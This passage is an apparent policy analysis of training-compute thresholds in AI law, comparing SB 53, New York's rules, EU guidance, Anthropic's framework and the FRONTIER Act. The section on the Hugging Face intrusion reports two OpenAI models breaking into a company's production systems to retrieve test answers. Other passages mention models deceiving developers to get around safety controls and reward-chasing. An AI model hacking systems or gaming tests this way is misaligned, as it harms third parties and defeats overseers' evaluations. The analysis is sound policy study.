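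New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which SB 53's definitions lack. If A and B had planned the model together, New York could plausibly add up their compute, but it would be unlikely to do so if B had only downloaded what A published. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

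The European Commission applies a separate test to modified models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

The Commission chose a fraction because processing the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold could cover someone who makes a small adjustment to a very large model but not someone who completely overhauls a small one.

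If the modifier doesn't know and cannot estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed number applies. For a model with systemic risk, that number is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Company B's work on A's base model | Share of A's 6 × 10^25 | Responsible if B knows A's total? | Responsible if B cannot know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2 × 10^25 | Exactly one third | No | Yes |
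| Reinforcement learning, 3 × 10^25 | One half | Yes | Yes |
| Both, 5 × 10^25 | Five sixths | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, B avoids the duties because its fine-tuning used exactly a third of A's compute, and the test requires more than a third. If A keeps its total secret, the test uses the fallback number instead. B's fine-tuning is six times that number, so B becomes responsible. A modifier can therefore take on duties because another company declined to publish its compute. That seems unfair to B, though it encourages modifiers to choose base models whose developers disclose their compute.

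The same test applies to ordinary general-purpose models, which in the Commission's view generally start at about 10^23 FLOP. A third of that costs about $13,000 on the most favourable rental assumption used earlier. The duties at this level are much lighter and cover only the modification. They mainly require documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data. The Commission thinks few modifications currently meet the test. But to find every modifier who owed these documents, officials would have to look at cloud customers with quite ordinary bills.

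Some customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service and never receive the weights. In these cases, the Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If it was the developer, the compute used for customers' fine-tuning jobs may belong in the developer's total. The developer could add up that compute from billing records without reading customers' data.

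### Totals that a developer can calculate alone

A developer can add up compute across its own accounts with almost no loss of privacy, because it planned and paid for the jobs itself and nobody has to examine an outsider's records. Under the Commission's guidelines, it must estimate the total before its large pre-training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, track actual use for as long as the model exists. A model that began at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and received an update of 5 × 10^23 FLOP every three months would pass the EU threshold with its fifth update. The developer would then report the total to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate.

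Training a model across several distant sites still requires someone to coordinate them, and that person knows how many chips each site is using. Chips in one building exchange results over very fast links after each small step. Connections between distant sites are slower, so developers usually have the sites exchange less or do separate parts of the job.

Large developers already train models on more than one cluster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. There are few public estimates of how much compute each site contributed, so it is hard to judge how often a single data centre would supply only a small share. The state definitions count operations wherever they take place, so a developer must add up the compute from all the sites, whether it owns them or rents them from different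 companies.

A consortium can add up its compute in the same way. When several organisations build a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as responsible, and the coordinator can collect each member's total under the consortium's agreement. Three universities that jointly trained a language model would need to exchange a few numbers, but not their students' work.

These totals are only as reliable as the developers who report them. *FLOP around and find out*, an essay on international AI agreements, points out that the EU and California thresholds rest entirely on self-reports, and argues that rival nations would need a technical way to check them. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers the verification of both declared and undeclared training runs. For a declared run, an inspector can ask the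 developer for its logs. For an undeclared run, the evidence would have to come from someone else, so aggregation would start to affect people other than the developer.

### The lower level at which providers would keep records

Suppose a government wants to be able to reconstruct any total of 10^26 FLOP from cloud providers' records, even if the work was split into twenty jobs at each of five providers. If those 100 jobs are equal in size, each is 10^24 FLOP, so every provider would have to keep and share records of jobs at that level, a hundredth of the legal threshold. In general, the record-keeping level is the threshold divided by the number of providers and by the number of jobs at each.

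A job of 10^24 FLOP takes about 80 B200 chips running efficiently for 100 days and costs $380,000 or more, which university laboratories, drug companies and fairly small start-ups can afford. For the hypothetical provider with 500,000 such chips and 100,000 customers, the maximum number who could have bought enough chip time in a year rises from about 350 at 10^26 FLOP to about 35,000 at 10^24. Far fewer would actually buy that much, but the provider could no longer rule out, from its chip count alone, that a third of its customers had done so.

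The records would also have to show which model each job started from and which model it produced. Chip-hours can show that a customer bought 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but not whether the customer trained one model in twenty stages or twenty unrelated models. The total counts toward a threshold for a single model only in the first case. Providers do not routinely see this information, and collecting it would bring them much closer to inspecting customers' work.

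Combining the records requires a way to recognise the same customer at different companies, such as a shared identity number or matching ownership files. The combined file would show which suppliers a firm uses, how much it spends with each, and when it is busiest. That information would be valuable to competitors, and some customers, such as research hospitals, might want to keep it private. Adding up compute across different customers is more intrusive, because officials applying New York's "acting in concert" wording from outside would have to examine which customers work together as well as how much compute they use.

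European law treats keeping such records as an interference even if nobody looks at them, as the Irish phone-data case established. Providers already hold billing totals, which reduces the additional interference but does not remove it, because they would have to store more detail, perhaps for longer, and share it with others.

A government could narrow the exchange by having each provider add up the compute in each customer's jobs before sharing anything. If five providers together supplied 10^26 FLOP, at least one must have supplied 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more. Only customers above that level at some provider would need a further check, and the other providers would answer questions about those named customers instead of sending in all their records. At the invented provider, at most about 1,800 customers could be above this level, compared with the earlier maximum of 35,000. Like the American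 phone-records programme, the check would start from named targets, but it could stop at their own accounts instead of going on to their contacts.

The assumption of five providers is a policy choice. With ten, the level for a further check would be 10^25. The more providers officials want to allow for, the lower the level and the more customers it covers who have no connection with frontier models. The benefit also shrinks, because a developer that has filed its own total is already known, and a developer with one very large supplier can be found from that supplier's bills. Under the third step of the proportionality test, a government would have to explain why those two sources were not enough before it built a shared database.

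Longer counting periods make the problem worse. Epoch AI found that training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend a frontier run could last a full year by around 2029 (90 percent range: 2026 to 2036). If the count also includes every later modification, as under the Commission's approach, an outside check could need records from a model's whole life. A developer can easily keep those records for its own models, but a cloud provider would have to keep them for every customer whose computing might one day form part of a frontier model, and at 10^24 FLOP per job it could not reliably tell in advance which customers those were.

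## How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold written into a statute stays the same while chips get cheaper and training methods improve. As large training runs become affordable and common, the threshold covers more developers. Developers also learn to build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, so officials who monitor only the covered group miss some of the developers they are looking for.

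If more developers cross the threshold, the claim that it covers only a few becomes weaker. This is mostly a problem of burden, since fifty covered companies would still be a narrow group by the standards of surveillance law. The privacy defence suffers more if dangerous models fall below the threshold, because a measure must serve its aim to pass the second step of the proportionality test. Even a light duty on a handful of companies achieves little if it misses the dangerous models.

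A fixed threshold can stop covering the most capable developers even if the number of covered developers stays the same. If five established developers find methods that need less compute and drop below 10^26 FLOP while five newcomers pass it, the total does not change, but officials may no longer be monitoring the five most capable companies.

### Larger runs become common

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the first form of erosion up to 2028. They projected how much compute the world would devote to training each year and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. Their ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

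| Threshold | Models on Epoch AI's 2025 list | Forecast for the end of 2028 | Developers, at 2.75 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 103 to 306 | 37 to 111 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 16 to 54 |

The last column is a crude conversion from models to developers. It assumes the same ratio as on Epoch AI's list, where 12 developers account for 33 models. On that assumption, a 10^26 FLOP threshold would cover a few dozen developers by the end of 2028 instead of a handful. The 10^25 forecast implies that the number of models will double about every two years from mid-2025 at the low end and every 13 months at the high end. Kumar and Manning also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

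By late 2026, few models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than this path implies or than the roughly 30 that Epoch AI projects by the start of 2027. Much of the gap is probably due to developers not disclosing their training compute, so the low count doesn't refute either forecast. But both forecasts extrapolate from years when developers used extra compute for larger training runs. If developers now use more of it for experiments or for answering users, the forecasts will be too high, and the low count will partly reflect the second form of erosion.

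Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the covered group would stay about the same size.

However, a threshold that rose with the compute used to train frontier language models, which has grown about fivefold a year, would make it easier to develop dangerous capabilities without crossing it. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for any given dangerous capability. If they reduce it threefold a year, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed would grow fifteenfold a year.

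Faster chips also enlarge the screened group, even if the threshold stays the same. If the invented cloud provider replaced its 500,000 B200s with the same number of chips ten times as fast, the number of customers who could have bought enough chip time for 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 350 to about 3,500. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would have the same effect.

### Anthropic's models below 10^26

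On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took far less, and the models below 10^26 included ones that advanced the frontier of AI capability. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute and that much recent progress came from better algorithms as well as more compute. He concluded that regulators who look only at 10^26 could miss some strong models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended a lower one.

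The disclosure is fairly credible because it could hurt Anthropic. Laboratories usually keep training compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it would help competitors. He also expected a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But the statement also makes Anthropic look efficient, and his belief that it trains more efficiently than other companies is partly a guess, since he admitted that he cannot see their training data.

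Outside estimates may have been too high partly because of how analysts make them. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores assumes a stable relationship between the two. Better algorithms change that relationship, so an unusually efficient developer will appear to have used more compute than it did.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) treated the news as bad for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, replied that Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks several earlier Opus models probably used less.

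The thread also includes a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. The clarification doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, and the state laws count every operation equally whatever its precision. Nesov had guessed that pre-training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. He now guesses that Anthropic used half as much hardware and 16-bit arithmetic, which chips usually perform at half the speed. Together these changes would reduce the total to about 7.5 × 10^25. Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic halves the number of operations counted under the laws, even if the chips run for just as long.

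If even one Claude model passed 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also describes a duty to publish a report with each new model, but that duty applies only to models above the threshold. The threshold probably still identifies the right company, but California required no such report for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

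### Why a smaller run can produce a stronger model

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Developers improve it by choosing better data, changing the model's architecture or wasting fewer operations. Some of the biggest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning after pre-training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published evidence of this on the same day as McCandlish's statement. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had proposed pre-training loss as a common speed limit for the industry. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is the quantity that scaling laws connect with compute. Kaplan compared it with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家 reported these figures for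 OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores below both o1 and o3, so a limit on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which can raise capability considerably without changing pre-training loss.

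These figures weaken the inference from fewer prediction errors to more capability, which is one step in the argument for thresholds. But thresholds are set in compute, which is a different quantity from prediction error. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward a model's total, so it misses a model that gained capability this way only if the reinforcement learning used little compute relative to the capability it added. Kaplan's evidence is therefore stronger against Heim and Koessler's preference for counting only pre-training than against California's broader count.

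Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. A threshold that counted only pre-training would create a similar incentive, and could make models more dangerous as well as harder to find.

The timing of the wider trend fits his account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't show that these caused the acceleration, and developers were also using much more compute in those years.

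Distillation lets a small training run benefit from a large one. If a developer spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and 2 × 10^25 on a smaller one that imitates it, the smaller model may be nearly as capable on many tasks, even though its own training compute is far below 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, may have gained part of its ability from the larger Mythos 5 in this way.

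The gap in the rule is tolerable when one company trains both models, because the larger model already puts that company in the covered group. The gap is more serious when a second company distils the first company's model from its published outputs, because the second company may have no training run near the threshold, and neither its spending nor its chips would attract attention.

Developers and their customers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work for longer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Testers normally limit how much compute an agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that raising the limit changes the agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. Earlier results,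 which AISI published in March 2026, suggested that modest limits understate what models can do on cyberattack tasks.

The extra compute used to run a model doesn't count toward a training threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has the same legal status whether someone runs it for a minute or a month, and a customer with a large budget may be able to do things with it that the developer never saw in testing. Closing this gap would mean checking how customers run models, which would involve screening a much larger group.

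### How quickly the compute needed falls

If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years, and 10^25 after 1 / log₁₀ *g* years. Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. The table's last column assumes newer chips at the best efficiency considered earlier, where 8,000 B200s take 100 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

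| Yearly gain | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years | B200 chips for a 100-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 900 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2 |

In the first row, a 10^26 FLOP threshold stays useful for a few years. In the last row, the student with two rented chips could match today's 10^26 FLOP models in two years, and no compute threshold could separate her from a frontier developer.

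The sixtyfold yearly gain in the last row cannot be a long-run trend. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold in October 2023, a little over three years ago. If methods had improved that fast ever since, a model that took 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods would now take about 3 × 10^20, or less than two weeks on a single A100. Nobody can train such a model with so little compute. That rate might still describe a short period, or how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody has already demonstrated.

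The estimates differ partly because analysts hold different things constant. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is almost no progress if they measure the compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss, but a large gain if they measure the compute needed to reach a given test score. The choice of test matters too, because models can improve much faster at some tasks than at others, and most tests soon become too easy to tell strong models apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to place models and tests on a single scale, so that analysts can compare models that never took the same tests. The method does not assume how capability grows with time or compute.

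Another reason is that catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows that a capability is achievable, can read about some of the methods and may be able to distil the leader's model. Estimates that include followers will therefore be higher than those based on each year's best models. The follower's speed is often more relevant to a compute threshold, because what matters is when a dangerous capability becomes available to unmonitored companies.

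Errors in the compute figures may matter as much as any of this. Epoch AI's compute estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Suppose the true gain is 12 times a year, and an analyst compares two equally capable models released a year apart. If her figure for the older model is too high by a factor of 2.2 and her figure for the newer one is too low by the same factor, she will measure a gain of 58 times. If the errors are reversed, she will measure 2.5 times. These two results span almost the whole published range. With three years between the models, the same errors would give a yearly gain of between about 7 and 20 times, so estimates over longer periods deserve more trust.

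Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods which became available later in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. A developer using those methods could then match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, so by the end of the year a model right at the threshold could equal one that was well above it early in the year. Both of his figures are guesses, and the developer would need to know the new methods, which companies often keep secret.

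Legislatures are slow compared with these rates. A law that California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. If its drafters set the threshold in December 2026 to match some dangerous capability, by the time the law took effect developers could reach that capability with about a third of the compute at the lowest gain in the table, or about a seventh at a gain of six times a year.

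### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's response

In July 2026, while trying to retrieve the answers to a test, two OpenAI models broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. Only one of the two models had been publicly released, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The intrusion lasted several days and involved 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the analysis.

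McCandlish says that relying only on the 10^26 threshold left this incident outside regulation. If he is right, it is a serious example of the second form of erosion, because models capable of a sustained attack on a real company fell below the threshold. But he has no first-hand knowledge of how much compute OpenAI used.

The definition of a reportable incident may have been as much of an obstacle as the threshold. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as setting a high bar for reports. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. It defines a catastrophic risk by reference to 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion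 in theft or damage. Unless the models deceived OpenAI to get around safety controls, a break-in that injured nobody might not have been reportable even if the models had taken 10^27 FLOP to train, so a lower threshold might not have helped by itself.

Governor Newsom seems to have seen the definition as a gap. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reports companies must make. Their November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends independent testing, emergency power for the state to shut down a dangerous system, and reporting within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

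Some of its recommendations would measure something other than training compute. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and that the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, considers this its most important part.

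A share of total computing does not go out of date the way a training threshold does. A company that uses a fifth of its million chips for automated research would report 200,000 chips whether its latest model took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to train. The figure also relates more directly to McCandlish's concern that AI will speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which would make training thresholds go out of date faster.

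If the company reports only on its own research, the measure reveals little about anyone else. Wiblin warns that a company could relabel research as something else, so the law needs to define research carefully. If the definition also covered customers who use the company's models for AI research, the company would have to sort their work by purpose, which would intrude on them much more than counting chips.

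It is less clear whom the new duties would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises standards that "all AI companies" must follow, whereas Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. Taken literally, the Governor's version would end the exemption for small developers. Wiblin's would keep it, but it would still be hard to decide what counts as a frontier company when leading models can fall below 10^26 FLOP.

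The recommendations are not law, and the legislature does not return until 7 December. If adopted, they would make the threshold more important. Wiblin describes evaluators with full access to a company's people and information, which could include user records unless the law excludes them. A threshold rough enough to miss leading models would be hard to defend as the basis for such access.

### Compute as an early filter

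Critics anticipated much of this. In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She also thought governments overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale. Almost no model had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time, so there was little evidence at that scale to test her argument. The 2026 evidence supports her first point, at least for Anthropic's models.

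Part of this criticism doesn't undermine the case for using a threshold as an initial filter, because Heim and Koessler never claimed that compute measures danger precisely. They also want regulators to update the threshold as technology and markets change, and to supplement it with other measures. On this view, if a model above 10^26 FLOP turns out to be harmless, its developer has only had to submit a notification and run some tests.

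But later tests can correct a filter only when it picks out a harmless model. If it misses a dangerous one, nobody runs those tests. Defending thresholds as a rough first step therefore mainly answers the complaint that they cover too much. McCandlish's disclosure concerns models that they leave out, and for those this defence offers little beyond advice to update the number.

The best remaining argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, as the European Commission's guidelines require. Kaplan would replace a single limit with several checks, including capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. The scores and tests require a trained model, so officials who want warning before a model exists have few numbers to ask for other than compute estimates.

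This argument supports the EU's law better than California's SB 53. The EU's notification duty can apply during training or earlier, whereas SB 53's main report on a model is due on release. By then the developer can test what the model does, so California could base that duty on test results instead of compute with little loss of warning. The rule would be somewhat less certain, because a company can calculate FLOP itself but may dispute which tests matter and how much compute an agent should have in them.

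Anyone can test a publicly released model without examining cloud customers' records, but test results would not help officials find developers who don't disclose their models. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and officials can learn about such a model only from its developer, an employee, the company that supplies the chips or the victim of an attack.

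## Proposals to lower the threshold and whom each would bring in

If strong models can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the obvious remedy is a lower threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25, and the revoked federal order used 10^23 for biological models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race toward superhuman AI, has proposed a treaty that would start monitoring at about 10^22. These thresholds would cover very different kinds of organisation.

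### Who can afford each threshold

The table extends the earlier cost estimates to lower thresholds. The lower rental estimate assumes B200 chips at 65 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, and the higher one assumes H100s at 40 percent and $4.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | B200s for 100 days | Rent | Who comes in at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 8,000 | $38 million to $278 million | Leading AI companies, the largest technology firms, a few heavily funded start-ups |
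| 10^25 | 2,900 | 800 | $3.8 million to $28 million | Well-funded start-ups, large companies outside the AI industry, national laboratories |
| 10^24 | 290 | 80 | $380,000 to $2.8 million | Universities, drug companies, fairly small start-ups |
| 10^23 | 29 | 8 | $38,000 to $280,000 | Single research groups, small firms, a few wealthy hobbyists |
| 10^22 | 3 | 1 | $3,800 to $28,000 | Students and other individuals |

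A threshold of 10^25 operations would bring in a number of start-ups, and one of 10^24 would bring in universities. Individuals would mostly come in at 10^22. A student renting two B200s would reach 10^22 in about forty days, for less than $4,000. A home computer with four good gaming cards could also reach it, in under ten months at peak speed.

Most organisations that could afford to train a model above a threshold never will. Thousands of companies could spend $4 million on training, but Epoch AI's 2025 list has only 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP. The number of developers covered therefore grows fairly slowly as the threshold drops. The number of customers that compute providers have to screen grows much faster, because providers can rule out fewer of them from their bills alone.

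Falling compute prices have the same effect as a lower threshold. If an operation cost a tenth as much, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost what one of 10^24 costs now, and universities could afford it. The price would fall that far in about eight years if it halved every two and a half years.

### Anthropic's case for 10^25

Anthropic (2026) published its proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June. The duties would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says these numbers reflect its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It adds that this amount may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

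About eight of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list would probably meet the size test: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei. Inflection would fail it, and so would Mistral and Zhipu based on their 2025 revenue, unless they now spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Aramco would probably fail too, because Anthropic, unlike California, would count only revenue derived from AI.

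A 10^26 threshold probably covers most of those eight companies already, so the lower threshold would mainly bring in more of their models. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Anthropic's own framework would require one for any model above 10^25 that was materially more capable in a risk area than its predecessors, or that had weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

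The framework is more lenient on small companies than existing state law. A start-up below both size limits would have no duties, however large its models, while California, New York and Illinois would still require it to publish reports and disclose incidents. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it is "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED was less sure, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars and a handful of promising start-ups might qualify.

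In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill. A company spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

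The law firm Baker Botts describes the size test as part of the framework. The test probably carried over into the draft bill, since Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. His statement appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

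The framework would have a government agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, but the draft bill may not give an agency much power to act on such a review. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls the draft's rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent" compared with those in a rival bill. If the agency couldn't change the coverage criteria, the threshold would stay at 10^25 until Congress passed another law, while training runs of that size would get cheaper every year.

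### The FRONTIER Act and who could change its threshold

The rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House with four other members on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a multiplication sign between the 10 and the 26, which would literally mean 260 operations, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the intended figure of 10^26.

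The Act has three tiers of duties:

- Every company that has trained or started training a frontier model must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government. These are companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.
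- Very large developers must also let a licensed verification organisation assess their safety work continuously. The limits are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same three years.

The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. The lowest tier has no revenue minimum. The sponsors' June discussion draft had placed the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Canary Institute objected that a rich laboratory with nothing to sell would escape, such as SSI, valued at $32 billion. The sponsors widened the covered group within seven weeks without changing the compute threshold.

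The example companies in the next table are invented, and each has had the same yearly figures for three years.

| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI firm, largest model 6 × 10^25, $5 billion AI revenue | No duties | No duties | Full duties |
| Start-up, model at 2 × 10^26, no revenue, $200 million on research | Basic duties | Basic duties | No duties |
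| Start-up, model at 2 × 10^26, no revenue, $1.5 billion on research | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties |
| Start-up, model at 2 × 10^26, $60 million AI revenue, $400 million on research | Basic duties | Large-developer duties | No duties |
| Oil company, one model at 1.1 × 10^25, little AI revenue | No duties | No duties | No duties, unless it spends over $1 billion on AI research |

McCandlish's disclosure made the case in the first row urgent, and only Anthropic's proposal covers it. Although the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's, the Act covers the start-ups in the second and fourth rows, which Anthropic's proposal would exempt.

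The Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise but not lower the compute threshold and the size limits by regulation. The Under Secretary must set each at the level that best separates developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from those whose activities do not, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances usually justify a lower threshold, which the official could not adopt. Every two years the official must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. The Canary Institute wants Congress to let the official lower the threshold, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* also notes that the threshold can only be raised.

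The bill's text prevents the regulator from changing the threshold numbers and so eventually reaching open-source developers, a possibility raised in an early reaction that Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2*. But the regulator would still have a little influence over who passes 10^26, because the Under Secretary writes the criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, and compute used for such modifications counts toward a model's total.

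The Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and Trahan's office says the Act targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If it passed, California could not respond to strong models below 10^26 operations by requiring safety reports for models at or above 10^25, and only Congress could impose that requirement.

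Earlier federal bills also reserved the decision for Congress. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes at least every two years. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Both bills set the initial threshold at 10^26. Congress has not passed any of these bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

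### David Sacks's objection

On 17 October 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser in 2025, attacked Anthropic's draft in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

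Sacks first asked whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier. If "frontier" means the largest training runs, it is not, since the largest known run is about fifty times bigger. Anthropic, however, chose the number based on how much training a dangerous model needs. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can break into a company's systems, larger runs elsewhere do not make it safer. The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of the threshold, and someone who wants to cover only the leading developers could accept all of Anthropic's facts and still reject 10^25.

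Sacks's prediction would probably be right if compute were the only condition. A start-up can already pass 10^25 for between $4 million and $28 million, and far more companies could do so if prices fell by 90%. The size test would also require $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Very few start-ups ever reach either, so "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration if the draft keeps the test.

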